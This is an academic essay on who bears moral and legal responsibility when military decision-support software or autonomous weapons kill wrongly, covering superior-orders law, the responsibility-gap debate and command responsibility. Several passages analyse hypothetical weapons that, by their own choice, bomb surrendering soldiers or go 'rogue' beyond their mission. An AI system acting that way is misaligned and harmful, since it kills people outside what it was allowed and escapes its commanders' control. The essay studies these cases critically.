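Applbaum (2000) argues in *Ethics for Adversaries* that roles "ordinarily cannot mint moral permissions", though he writes more about lawyers, politicians and business people than about soldiers. He imagines a country called Badland, where people cheat one another, dump poison and dodge their debts for their own benefit. In Roland, people do the same things, but each acts as a trustee for somebody else, and they all pride themselves on their virtue. Applbaum asks how acting for a client could turn a wrong into a duty. One common answer is to redescribe the act, so that a lawyer who misleads a jury is engaging in zealous advocacy rather than lying. Applbaum replies that the old description still applies. An officer who "services a target" has still killed whoever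 was in the building, and we can still ask whether he should have.

His most memorable example is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris. Louis XVI appointed Sanson, who later executed the king and then members of each defeated faction of the Revolution. Applbaum constructs the best defence he can for Sanson in an argument with a critic named Mercier, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 26 Applbaum, "Professional Detachment"* sets out. Sanson says that if he refused to execute prisoners he thought innocent, every execution he did carry out would express his personal verdict, and he would become a hired assassin. Mercier answers that he is asking Sanson only to refuse to kill some of the people the law has condemned, not to kill anyone it has spared. Mercier seems to have the stronger argument, because an officer who refuses some strikes does not thereby start choosing his own targets.

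Estlund condemns Sanson too, because the revolutionary authorities sent him many people to execute for plainly political reasons. The two sides agree that orders from a bad institution don't excuse the person who follows them, and that even a good institution's mistake is an injustice to the victim. They disagree about whether the person who carries out that injustice also commits a wrong. Estlund thinks that person does not if a good procedure gave the decision to someone else. McMahan and Applbaum think the victim still has a complaint against the person who did the killing.

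Estlund (2025), in *The Weight of Authority in War*, admits that his position "intuitively rankles", but argues that the alternative does too. If only considerations of death and injury could justify killing, a country defending its independence might have no right to kill invading conscripts who were neither to blame for the war nor individually dangerous.

In the same paper Estlund limits his defence to cases where the authority has already considered any significant evidence the soldier has. In 2007 he had also left room for an exception if the jailer had seen the crime himself and knew that the convict had not committed it. Massimo Renzo, in *Political Authority and Unjust Wars* (2018), defends a similar duty to obey, but on Estlund's reading it lapses if the soldier has inquired properly and is justifiably confident that the order is unjust. *Between Traditionalism and Revisionism* (2023)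 objects that neither Estlund nor Renzo adequately separates the wrongful orders that bind from those that don't.

This narrows the dispute a good deal in targeting, because an operator watching live video is an eyewitness. If she sees children playing outside a building that the file lists as a barracks, she has evidence that was not available to the people who approved the target. She then has no reason to go ahead on Estlund's argument and a strong reason not to on McMahan's.

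### Superior orders in law

In 1921 a German court convicted two naval officers who had helped their commander, Patzig, attack survivors in lifeboats. Articles of War's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* quotes the judgment, which held that the officers knew the people in the boats were defenceless and should have refused to obey. Nuremberg Municipal Museums' *Birth of international criminal law* quotes Principle IV of the Nuremberg Principles, under which a person who acted on orders remains responsible "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him".

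Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, allows a narrow defence for people who followed orders. ICRC's *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court* prints the article in full. The defence applies only if the accused had a legal duty to obey the order, the accused did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so in practice the defence applies mostly to war crimes.

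*Al Hassan Symposium*, Fin-Jasper Langmack's post on Articles of War, describes the article as a compromise between governments that wanted no such defence and others, chiefly the United States, that wanted one for soldiers who could not easily judge an order in the confusion of war. The court first discussed it in the Al Hassan judgment of 2024, in three of the judgment's 822 pages. The judges held that the defence covers people who commit a crime but not those who assist. If later judges agree, an analyst or planner could be denied a defence available to the pilot. Langmack objects that people who assist from a distant command centre may find it even harder to tell whether an order is lawful.

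Article 33 may matter less for automated targeting than the ordinary rules on mistakes of fact. Vallini gives the example of a pilot whose superior tells him to bomb a missile depot. The target is really an area full of civilians, but the pilot has no way of seeing this. He does not intend to kill civilians, so he commits no international crime. This holds even if more care would have revealed the mistake, because negligence is not enough to convict a subordinate. If he suspected the truth and accepted the risk, he could be liable, though Vallini thinks not under the Rome Statute. A careless pilot could still deserve moral blame.

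Vallini thinks orders rarely cause mistakes of fact, because commanders want accurate orders and military hierarchies exist partly to produce them. That may be true of orders that a person has thought about. But software that misidentifies one target in twenty will routinely give officers false information.

### When a recommendation works like an order

Vallini thinks that orders both guide and coerce people. They guide by giving people a clear rule in a confusing situation, and often the relief of feeling that someone else has taken responsibility. They coerce through trained obedience or fear of punishment. A decision-support system can also guide people. A score of 94 next to a building, for example, spares the operator a hard judgement, though experiments are needed to show how far people defer to such scores. But the system cannot coerce operators, because software cannot discipline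 them and they have no duty to obey it.

A commander might issue a standing instruction to approve every recommendation with a score of 90 or more unless the operator can give a specific reason to reject it. The operator then needs a reason only for rejecting a recommendation. The order here is the commander's instruction, not the software's recommendation, because Article 33 concerns orders from governments and human superiors. A court might well find that the instruction was not manifestly unlawful, because it does not direct anyone to attack civilians. The problem arises only in the particular strikes where the software is wrong.

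Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, argues that moral responsibility lies with the people who delegate tasks to a machine and ought to recognise its limits. The commander is therefore responsible for choosing the threshold of 90 and for what he knew, or should have known, about the errors above it. This does not settle what the operator may do. On Skerker's account, she could rely on the instruction only if it met his second rule. It fails that rule if a two-minute check would catch many of the errors with little military disadvantage, because adding the check would better respect people's rights. It is also doubtful whether Estlund's honest mistake standard is met. If the operator relies on the software, the commander relies on the operator's approval and the engineers assume that both are checking, then nobody is carefully checking who is in the building.

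### What a real power to refuse needs

An operator needs more than a "reject" button to have the power to refuse. Vallini notes that armies may deny subordinates "the time, opportunities, authority and procedures" to examine their orders critically. Someone reviewing a machine's recommendations seems to need time to examine the target, information that does not come from the system she is checking, authority to stop the strike, and protection from reprisal if she does.

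In a hypothetical case, a lieutenant works under the standing instruction. The software gives a warehouse a score of 94 as a rocket store because lorries arrive there at night. The lorries carry flour, and several families are sleeping in the warehouse. She approves the strike, which kills the families.

If she had ten minutes, could watch drone video and consult an analyst who doesn't use the software, could stop the strike, and had nothing to fear from stopping it, her role does not excuse approving it without looking. Estlund's argument does not excuse her either, because it was her job to catch the mistake, which makes her closer to the jury than to the jailer.

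If she instead had only twenty seconds per target, she is not to blame for failing to find out about the flour, because she could not have done so. But this excuse covers only what she could not have learned in twenty seconds. If the first image showed washing lines and children, she had enough time to notice them. She also should not have recorded the target as checked. Responsibility for the missing check passes to whoever set the pace, which may be the commander or a higher headquarters that demanded a certain number of targets over the commander's objections.

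If she has plenty of time but no independent information, she could study the warehouse for an hour and learn nothing, because every image label and summary she can open comes from the same software. This puts her in the position of Vallini's pilot, which is probably her best excuse. McMahan's point about stakes limits that excuse if she knew she had no other source. If one in twenty such recommendations is wrong, she can reasonably believe this one is probably right, but after approving forty she should expect to have made about two mistakes. She ought to tell the commander that her approvals provide no independent check. Once she has, responsibility passes mainly to him for continuing to require them, and partly to the procurement official who bought a system that hides its evidence. The engineers also share responsibility if they concealed the error rate. She still owes investigators an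 honest account of what was on her screen.

Suppose instead that she lacks only authority. She spots the sacks of flour and rejects the target, but her rejection only sends the file to a major, who approves it. If she reported the flour clearly and in time, she is not to blame for his decision, and he can no longer plead a mistake of fact. But if he then tells her to send the coordinates to the aircraft, she should refuse. Her inability to stop the strike does not excuse helping with it, any more than Patzig's rank excused his officers. She may expect someone else to send the coordinates anyway, but McMahan points out that a soldier who fights risks doing wrong himself, even if his replacement would do just as much harm.

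The excuse is weakest when only protection is missing. The lieutenant might approve the warehouse as a target, even though she suspects that civilians are inside, because the last officer who rejected many recommendations lost his post. Vallini explains that ordinary, proportionate discipline does not amount to duress, which requires something like a threat to kill the subordinate or harm her family. He quotes Judge Cassese, who argued in a 1997 dissent that a soldier facing a plainly unlawful order can claim duress only if he first refused and then gave in to a threat to life or limb. The lieutenant's fear for her career might reduce her blame a little, but she still bears most of it.

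In this version the commander who punished rejections also becomes responsible, but this does not reduce her responsibility. Schieman makes a similar point about Steven Green, an American soldier who murdered an Iraqi family after telling a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Green's superiors were to blame for leaving him on duty, but this did not lessen his guilt.

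Protection for refusing may matter more to operators than it did to riflemen. According to Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, McMahan cites S.L.A. Marshall's disputed estimate that only about 15 to 20 percent of combatants in the Second World War fired their weapons, and most of the others were not jailed for it. A rifleman could refuse to kill without telling anyone, but a decision-support system can record every approval, rejection and delay under an officer's name. A lieutenant who often refuses will then stand out in the records, and her commander will have to decide how to interpret them.

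## The argument that no one is responsible, and replies from role

A lieutenant who approves a target she suspects is full of civilians is to blame if they die. A commander who ignores a report that a drone cannot recognise a surrender is likewise to blame if it kills people who are surrendering. Philosophers disagree more about who is responsible for wrongful killings that nobody ordered, expected or carelessly allowed. According to a well-known argument, sufficiently autonomous weapons would cause killings for which nobody is responsible, so armies should not use them.

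### Machines that learn on the job

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the term "responsibility gap" for a problem with machines that learn. He starts from the ordinary case, in which the manufacturer specifies what a machine will do, and whoever switches it on accepts responsibility for the results as long as it behaves as specified. If a candle sets fire to a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias thinks this is fair because responsibility requires control, and the specification gives the user control.

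Sometimes nobody has enough control over an outcome to be responsible for it. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a rover on Mars by radio. The signal takes 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides a hole, and the rover falls in. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss.

Now suppose that the rover drives itself and learns from experience which kinds of ground are hard to cross. It falls into a hole again. The technician gave no command, and the programmer chose a sensible algorithm and implemented it correctly. The rover fell in partly because of what it had learned on Mars.

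The problem is hard to solve by improving the design of such machines. A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of many connections, so people can test it but cannot read its contents directly to see what it has learned or missed. A system that learns by trial and error while in use has to make errors, so a better manufacturer could not have removed all of them. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to take responsibility for them. He does not think giving up these machines is realistic.

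An army could avoid part of this problem by testing a drone's software and then freezing it, so that the version it deploys is the one that passed. The army would still find it hard to know what the software had failed to learn, such as how to recognize a surrender at dusk.

### Programmer, commander, machine

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, gave the best-known version of the argument about weapons. *Killer Robots* neither cites Matthias nor uses his term, so it does not seem to have drawn on him directly, although Oimann describes Sparrow as applying the term. Sparrow and Matthias both assume that responsibility requires control and that people lose control of a machine that learns. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, point out that for Matthias a gap opens once a machine adapts and its behaviour is no longer fully predictable, while Sparrow also requires the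 machine to act for reasons and have some ability to choose its own ends.

The version of the surrendering soldiers story in which the drone misclassifies them comes from Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*. In Sparrow's original, the weapon knows that the soldiers have laid down their arms and bombs them anyway, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or to frighten other soldiers, or in revenge for destroyed robots. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom we should try when a weapon does it.

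In outline, his argument runs:

1. An army may use a kind of weapon only if, as a rule, we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. A sufficiently autonomous weapon may kill people wrongly by its own choice.
3. Unless they were negligent, the people who designed and programmed it are not responsible for such a killing, because they could neither predict nor control the choice.
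4. The commander who sent it is not responsible, because the orders influenced the choice but did not determine it.
5. The weapon is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
6. There are no other candidates.
7. So we cannot justly hold anyone responsible for such killings (from 2 to 6).
8. So armies may not use such weapons (from 1 and 7).

The first premise allows for accidents, which happen in every war. It rules out weapons that, by their nature, typically make it impossible to find anyone responsible, and Sparrow thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines. He argues that we treat our enemies "like vermin" if nobody accepts responsibility for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why that person acted. The rules of war would also lose much of their force if there were nobody to prosecute.

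Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, whom we don't hold responsible for what their children do once the children have left home. The commander is a harder case, because we do hold commanders responsible for artillery shells that land off target. Sparrow accepts that existing autonomous weapons are similar enough for the same rule to apply. But he thinks a weapon that really chooses its own targets is different, and that holding the commander responsible becomes less fair as the weapon becomes more autonomous.

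To punish the weapon itself, we would have to make it suffer in a way that could move us to sympathy. A machine capable of that would be a moral person, so sending it to war would no longer spare anybody's life. Sparrow expects weapons to remain, for the foreseeable future, in a similar position to child soldiers, who are too autonomous for their commanders to control but understand too little to be responsible.

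Requiring a human to approve every attack would avoid the problem in the short to medium term. Sparrow expects armies to drop the requirement eventually, because people are slow and an enemy can jam the radio links between them and the weapons. Human approval also may not avoid the problem completely. Sparrow asks whether we can hold a pilot responsible for acting on a wrong label when software labels aircraft as friend or foe and the pilot has to act very quickly.

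### Control over a risk

Himmelreich attacks the fourth premise. He grants that responsibility requires control and argues that the commander has some. On his definition, a commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order he or she can give such that:

- if the commander gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and
- if the commander did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

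An order to bomb a certain compound at a certain time passes this test, assuming the weapon is reliable. An order to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets does not give the commander control over whether the drone bombs a particular column, because in a similar situation it might have picked another target or none. But the commander does control whether there is a drone over the region that may or may not bomb something, which Himmelreich calls a probabilistic outcome. This outcome is more general, because the possible situations in which the drone bombs this column are a subset of those in which it is on patrol.

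He thinks this limited control is enough, and gives two cases to support this. In the first, a killer with two victims at his mercy starts a machine that will randomly kill one of them. The killer doesn't control which one dies, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. In the second, a mountain rescue commander orders rangers to attempt a risky rescue, and the injured climber and a ranger die. The commander wanted everyone to survive and may not be to blame, but can still be asked to explain the decision.

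Himmelreich says that three claims many people find plausible cannot all be true: the commander does not control the bombing of this column, responsibility requires control, and the commander is responsible for the bombing. People who believe in moral luck can reject the second claim. Himmelreich rejects the third and says that, strictly, the commander is responsible for taking a risk with people's lives. The reply also covers Sparrow's original case, because a weapon that kills on purpose is another way a mission may go wrong.

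But the probabilistic outcome, "some targets are bombed or no targets are bombed", is true of every patrol, including one that goes perfectly, so controlling it amounts to controlling whether the drone flies. This shows that the commander made a decision that others can question, but not whether the risk was large or reasonable. Himmelreich leaves open how unlikely a harm can be and still count as part of the risk the commander took.

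A role can supply some of what is missing. Himmelreich notes that the knowledge we expect of people and the risks they may take depend partly on their role obligations. His definition also implicitly relies on roles, because he assumes that no two officers have overlapping areas of control. Suppose another headquarters would have sent a drone if this commander hadn't. The column might then have been at risk either way, and we could no longer conclude from the definition that the commander had control, though we couldn't conclude the opposite either, because the definition gives only a sufficient condition. We would still expect an explanation from the commander, because the patrol was that officer's job.

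*The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio 2025) gives a simpler defense of the commander's control. Calderonio imagines a fully automated car factory that does nothing until a person presses a button. One day a part is missing, and the robots change the design and build a different car. He argues that the robots have not decided anything, because they are only carrying out a process that a person started. A person can stay in bed when the alarm goes off, and children eventually stop depending on their parents, but the factory cannot refuse to start and will never start by itself. Sparrow's commander, like the person who presses the button, could choose whether to activate the weapon, and could foresee that it might make errors. Calderonio concludes that we can blame the commander if the weapon kills the wrong person.

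That seems too quick. The soldiers would have lived if nobody had pressed the button, but also if the procurement official had refused to buy the drone. In an air force, the person who presses the button may be a junior operator following orders. So we can know who acted last without knowing whose job it was to think about surrenders. Foreseeing that a weapon might make errors can't be enough for blame either, since every weapon might. Elsewhere, Calderonio more carefully admits that it may be too much to hold the person at the button entirely responsible for the unexpected car, and claims only that his argument may help to narrow the gap.

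Wood (2024) claims that in almost all cases some human is obviously responsible for the decision to deploy an "autonomous" weapon and for what follows from it. This claim is easier to accept, and it is surely right if it means that somebody has a decision to explain. Whether that person also deserves blame depends on how good the decision was.

### How often a weapon may fail

Simpson and Müller first say they think the comparison to child soldiers supports the opposite conclusion. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and armed them. Kony and his lieutenants are responsible for the children's killings, however much the children decided for themselves, because it is at least negligent to give weapons to people who aren't competent to use them. Simpson and Müller contrast this with the murder of the British toddler James Bulger by two ten-year-olds in 1993.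 They think nobody was fully responsible for that murder if the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen it. An army that launches a drone is more like Kony than those parents, because it armed the drone and sent it to kill.

They then compare weapons to bridges. Somebody has to decide how reliable a bridge must be, considering what it is worth, what it would cost to make it stronger and who would suffer if it fell. They call the required reliability the tolerance level. The engineer must build to it, an official must check that the engineer did, and drivers must respect the posted limits. If a driver takes a 7-ton lorry over a bridge with a 5-ton limit and it collapses, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the concrete had too much sand in it, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. If the worst rain in 300 years brings it down, perhaps nobody is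 responsible.

An autonomous weapon's tolerance level includes how reliably it must attack only people it may lawfully attack. Public authorities must regulate its design and manufacture, engineers must meet the standard, and commanders must use the weapon only in the conditions for which the standard was set. Anyone who fails in these duties is to blame for the resulting wrongful killings. But perfect reliability may be impossible. If the standard allowed one attack on a non-combatant for every hundred on combatants, and everybody had done their job, nobody would be to blame for that one attack. Simpson and Müller accept that this is a gap, but they call it a gap in blameworthiness. They compare it to the anti-malarial drug Mefloquine. If it is acceptable for one patient in a thousand to hallucinate, the company that sells the drug is not to blame when a patient does, but it is still responsible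 and may owe the patient compensation.

An army cannot choose any tolerance level it likes. Simpson and Müller require that the weapon put enemy non-combatants at less risk than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as technology allows. To explain why this is fair, they imagine 20 million people who each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everybody's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another leaves only 11, but raises the risk to one million people to 1 in 100,000. Many would object to the second policy, although it saves more lives, because it puts some people in greater danger for the sake of others. A third policy removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the rest, leaving ten expected deaths. The benefits are unequal, but everyone is safer. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could be like the third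 policy, removing the risk to the army's own soldiers and reducing the risk to enemy non-combatants. They consider it a difficult question whether the weapons will be that good.

On this account, investigators looking into the bombed column should find out whether anyone had set a limit on how often the drone could attack people who were surrendering. A drone might have a low error rate for protected people overall because it is much better than human troops at sparing civilians, yet be much worse at recognising a surrender. For soldiers trying to surrender, it would be like the second policy, and whoever approved it because of that overall rate would share the blame.

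Oddly, the account also implies that whether anyone is to blame for these deaths may depend on how the same model of drone performed elsewhere, because an error rate over many attacks determines whether the drone was reliable enough. If a widow asked why her husband died, the army could reply that his death was within the permitted number. That might be true, but she would still want to know why the drone was over that road on that day, which the commander could tell her and the regulator and engineers could not.

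### Machines as subordinates

Another group of replies treats the drone as something like a soldier under command. The philosopher Sven Nyholm suggested in 2017 that we look to hierarchical collaborations, in which some agents are "under other agents’ supervision and authority" (quoted in Himmelreich). The drone may make decisions, but only within a mission that a person assigned to it. On this supervisory view, the person in charge is responsible. Nyholm admitted that he was not offering a fully worked-out theory. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke similarly argues that Sparrow's problem can be solved through the military chain of command.

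Sparrow holds that nobody else is responsible for what an autonomous agent does. Schieman replies that, if that were true, no soldier has ever been autonomous in war, since soldiers always share responsibility with the people who direct them. His example of a weapon under command is Captor, a mine that the US Navy introduced in the late 1970s. It listened for Soviet submarines and launched a torpedo when it heard one. It must sometimes have risked confusing a submarine with another ship, so its users had to choose where and when to lay it. Schieman concludes that the less a weapon understands, the more its commander must restrict its use. Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame commanders for such weapons, but Schieman would blame them even if it is unfair.

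On this view, if a drone cannot recognise a surrender, a commander may use it only where nobody is likely to surrender, for instance against unmanned missile launchers in empty desert.

Sparrow's original case is harder for the supervisory view. If a human pilot had knowingly bombed the prisoners against orders, he would be a murderer, and a commander who had trained and supervised him properly might not be to blame. If a drone replaces the pilot and the commander has still done everything properly, it seems wrong that the commander should become guilty of murder just because there is no pilot to convict. The supervisory view explains why commanders bear some blame of their own, but not why they should also bear the blame that Schieman calls "the soldier's share" of killing.

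Another objection to this view is that nobody can really supervise a machine whose behaviour they can't predict. Schulzke, quoted by Royakkers and Olsthoorn, replies that a learning robot can still do only what its initial programming allows. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) likewise argues that unpredictability need not rule out even self-learning weapons under some restricted conditions, and proposes collective responsibility to deal with the gap. But it would prohibit weapons that leave people out of the loop altogether.

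A commander may not need to predict each attack. It might be enough to limit the harm by choosing the area, the number of bombs and the length of the flight. If the commander knows that even those limits are unreliable, launching the drone is reckless and the commander is clearly to blame. Unpredictability excuses the commander only if careful tests had given good reason to think that the drone was predictable.

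### Signing for it in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a senior officer accept responsibility beforehand, which they call "blank check" responsibility. They agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything that happens in a war, but they think the officer needs no causal connection to a particular killing apart from the prior agreement.

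Signing a form cannot make an officer blameworthy, so the blame in this proposal seems fictional. Other burdens are easier to take on in advance. A person who guarantees a friend's loan owes the bank money if the friend doesn't pay, even though the guarantor has done nothing wrong. An officer could likewise agree to explain what the drone did, to resign if it committed an atrocity, or perhaps to pay compensation. Sparrow had already considered assigning responsibility to the commanding officer, and concluded that autonomous weapons are unfair either to the people they might kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

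Champagne and Tonkens could reply that the officer volunteered to accept responsibility, but an army might make signing such an agreement a condition of promotion. The people willing to sign also might not have the most power over the weapon. An ambitious colonel could take the blame for a drone that a minister insisted on buying and a company failed to test. The signature would then make it easier to blame a scapegoat than to investigate what went wrong.

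The proposal works better as an addition to other people's duties than as a replacement for them. If a general had signed for the drone, investigators and the soldiers' families would know whom to ask. But if the engineers had hidden a test in which the drone attacked people with their hands up, the general's signature would not make them any less to blame.

### When everyone has done their job

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps. There is a gap in culpability when nobody deserves blame. Gaps in moral and public accountability concern explaining oneself to other people and to the public, and a gap in active responsibility concerns the duty to prevent harm. A role can help with the last three because it gives someone the task of preventing the harm and lets others know whom to ask about it. It can't help with the first because it doesn't make someone who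 has done the job well culpable.

Sparrow's argument works only if "responsible" has the same meaning throughout. When he says that relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why, he is describing answerability. But he excludes the machine because nobody can punish it, and the commander because the punishment would be unfair. A commander can owe the relatives an explanation without deserving punishment. So if the first premise requires only someone who is answerable, the fourth premise is false whenever the army has put a person with real authority in charge of the weapon. If the first premise requires someone to blame, it seems too strong. Human soldiers sometimes kill the wrong people through reasonable mistakes, and most of us don't conclude that armies may not use human soldiers. Sparrow could answer that such deaths are occasional accidents with human soldiers but would be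 typical with autonomous weapons. Whether that is true depends on how often the weapons would kill wrongly without anyone being at fault.

The two versions of the surrender case suggest that responsibility gaps would not arise very often. On Himmelreich's definition, there is a gap only if a human who did the same thing would have been responsible for it. In the version with the misclassified column, a careful human pilot might have made the same mistake through the smoke, and would have had to explain it but would not have been to blame. Using a drone instead of that pilot therefore doesn't remove any blame. If a careful pilot would not have made the mistake, we should ask why the army accepted a drone that did, and we may find that someone was negligent.

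In Sparrow's original version, a human who did what the weapon did would have been guilty of murder. If the engineers, the buyers and the commander had all done their jobs, nobody would bear that blame, and no role could make someone bear it. But the case may be less likely than it looks. In a note, Sparrow explains that the weapon's "reasons" could simply result from weighing factors it was programmed to consider, such as preserving its own side's forces and damaging enemy morale. People chose those factors. If they let the burden of guarding prisoners count in favour of killing them, and added no rule against killing them, they were negligent. The gap in blame is real only if the weapon killed prisoners despite careful design and testing. Himmelreich mentions John Danaher's worry that the wish for retribution would then have no proper target. The soldiers' families might well feel that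 wish, and the commander would owe them a full account of what happened, but punishing an innocent officer would not give them what they wanted.

### Whether armies would ask

A role makes someone answerable only if the institution has created the role and expects its holder to answer. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) goes further and argues that any accountability gap results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice, not from the technology. This claim fits most versions of the surrender case, but not the one in which everyone was careful and the weapon still killed prisoners.

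Chomanski's *A Moral Bind?* (2023) argues that philosophers have paid too little attention to how real armies assign responsibility. Commanders at every level often have incentives not to hold anyone accountable. For example, a commander who investigates a subordinate's mistake may expose his own. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon investigated and found no violation of the law. It left discipline to two senior commanders, who recommended punishing nobody, and the defense secretary agreed. People had operated that drone and approved the strike, so the same institution seems unlikely to be stricter about a machine's decision. An officer might therefore accept responsibility for a machine's actions in advance, as Champagne and Tonkens propose, knowing that nobody would ever hold him to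 it.

Chomanski also worries that if the army did punish the officer for whatever a drone did, the officer might refuse to use drones even where they would save civilians. He compares this to drug regulation. Regulators get the blame when they approve a dangerous drug, but rarely when people die waiting for a good one, so they tend to be too slow. He cites a team at the US Food and Drug Administration that was ready to approve a new form of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. The team's supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign because of how it would look if anything went wrong.

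Both problems should be smaller if the officer owes an explanation and faces punishment only for actual fault. Such an officer has less to hide, and less reason to refuse a weapon that is safer than the alternatives. But the explanation has to be true, and the army that gives it may be the only one able to check it. The Pentagon first explained the Kabul strike as necessary to stop an attack by the Islamic State, and did not admit until September that the strike had killed civilians by mistake.

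## Commanders and the law of command responsibility

Armies may be slow to ask who should answer for a bad strike, but outside courts can apply the doctrine of command responsibility, a rule of international criminal law. It allows a court to convict commanders because of crimes their subordinates committed, even if the commanders neither ordered the crimes nor took part in them. The commanders are guilty because their position required them to prevent or punish such crimes, and they didn't. No other rule in force ties responsibility to a role in such detail, so people may reasonably hope that it could also cover killings by autonomous weapons.

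### From Yamashita to Bemba

General Tomoyuki Yamashita took command of Japanese forces in the Philippines in October 1944, as American troops began to retake the islands. His soldiers massacred civilians and prisoners. After the war, American prosecutors listed 123 acts, including the killing of more than 25,000 people in Batangas Province. They charged Yamashita with failing in his duty to control his troops, but did not allege that he had ordered any of the acts. A military commission sentenced him to death.

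The US Supreme Court let Yamashita's conviction stand in *In re Yamashita* (1946). The majority reasoned that the law of war could hardly protect civilians and prisoners if a commander was free to ignore what his troops did to them. A commander therefore had to take measures to protect them that were "within his power and appropriate in the circumstances".

Justice Murphy wrote in dissent that American forces had wrecked Yamashita's communications and broken up his army, and were now condemning him for losing control of it. He called this "the crime of inefficiency in controlling your troops" and found no such crime in international law. The military commission had considered these difficulties and still found that Yamashita did less than the circumstances required. The majority did not specify how much a commander has to know about his troops' crimes. According to a report of the trial in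 the Legal Tools Database, the prosecution argued that Yamashita "knew or must have known".

Later treaties and courts have tried to settle how much control and knowledge a commander must have had to be held responsible. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, deals with both. The ICRC's *Command responsibility and failure to act* explains that Article 87 requires commanders to prevent breaches by their forces and, where necessary, to suppress and report them. Under Article 86, superiors share responsibility for a subordinate's breach if they knew, or had information that should have led them to conclude, that it was happening or about to happen, and did not do everything feasible to stop it.

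The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia worked out the details of command responsibility in the Čelebići case, decided in 1998 and on appeal in 2001. Čelebići was a prison camp in Bosnia where guards killed and tortured Serb detainees. The judges considered whether each defendant had effective control, meaning a real ability to prevent or punish crimes, which a person can have without a formal appointment. They convicted the man who ran the camp in practice and acquitted a more prominent defendant because he had no such control. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) explains that the tribunal also required the commander to have had information that would have put him on notice. The information could be general, but a commander who had none was not guilty merely for failing to seek it.

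Article 28 of the Rome Statute is stricter with military commanders. Prosecutors at the International Criminal Court must show that:

- the commander had effective control over the forces that committed the crimes,
- the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that the forces were committing the crimes or about to, and
- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them to the authorities.

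Military commanders can be liable for crimes they "should have known" about. This standard covers negligence, so they have to find out what their troops are doing. The *Rome Statute*, as reproduced by Public.Law, sets a less strict standard for civilian superiors, who are liable only if they knew about the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them.

The court's leading case concerns Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia murdered, raped and pillaged in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. The trial judges convicted him in 2016, and the appeals judges acquitted him in 2018 by three votes to two. The majority thought the trial judges had given too little weight to the limits on what a commander can do about crimes in another country. According to Buchan and Tsagourias, the majority's approach is that judges should ask whether a commander's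 measures had serious shortcomings, whether he knew of those shortcomings, and whether he had the power to correct them. The appeals judges disagreed on whether prosecutors must also prove that the commander's failure helped to cause the crimes.

The doctrine of command responsibility is old but not fully settled, and national laws vary. Case Matrix Network's *Command Responsibility* counts at least 16 of the International Criminal Court's 123 member states that have adopted all or many of the requirements for military commanders in Article 28 of the Rome Statute, and at least 50 more that punish commanders in some other way. The United States is not a member. Its court-martial of the captain whose company massacred villagers at My Lai in 1968 required proof that he actually knew of the killings, and he was acquitted.

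Lawyers also disagree about what the commander is guilty of. On the prevailing view, the commander is guilty of the subordinates' crime, so a general who was careless about reading reports can be guilty of genocide. Critics think this punishes people for far more than they did. Buchan and Tsagourias think the commander is guilty of a separate wrong, dereliction of duty. The distinction matters for autonomous weapons because a commander can neglect a duty to control a weapon even if the weapon cannot commit a crime.

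### The drone as a subordinate

Prosecutors who charge the commander whose drone bombed the surrendering column could ask the court to treat the drone as the commander's subordinate. Buchan and Tsagourias make the fullest legal case for this approach. They write about autonomous cyber weapons, such as a more capable version of Stuxnet. Stuxnet was a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility, and its operators could not contact it once it was inside. Most of their reasoning would also apply to a drone. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, rejects treating a weapon as a subordinate.

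Buchan and Tsagourias disagree with Spadaro first about effective control. The trial judges in the Bemba case listed ten signs of it, including the power to give orders, to send forces into battle and withdraw them, and to promote or discipline their members. Buchan and Tsagourias think most of the signs fit a weapon that a commander can instruct, monitor and recall. Spadaro replies that commanders can direct and withdraw any weapon, yet nobody considers a missile a subordinate. The signs involving promotion, discipline and shared ideology make sense only for people.

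Buchan and Tsagourias accept that a commander may lack effective control if the weapon acts too fast or is out of contact, but they do not think a mistake alone shows this. When a soldier ignores an order, that is evidence that the commander has lost control, but a drone that misreads a white flag is still carrying out its order, though badly. They call a weapon rogue if it pursues its own goal outside the mission, and say that command responsibility could not arise in that case. So even the extended doctrine might not cover Sparrow's original case, where people would most want someone to convict, if the drone that decided to kill its prisoners counts as rogue.

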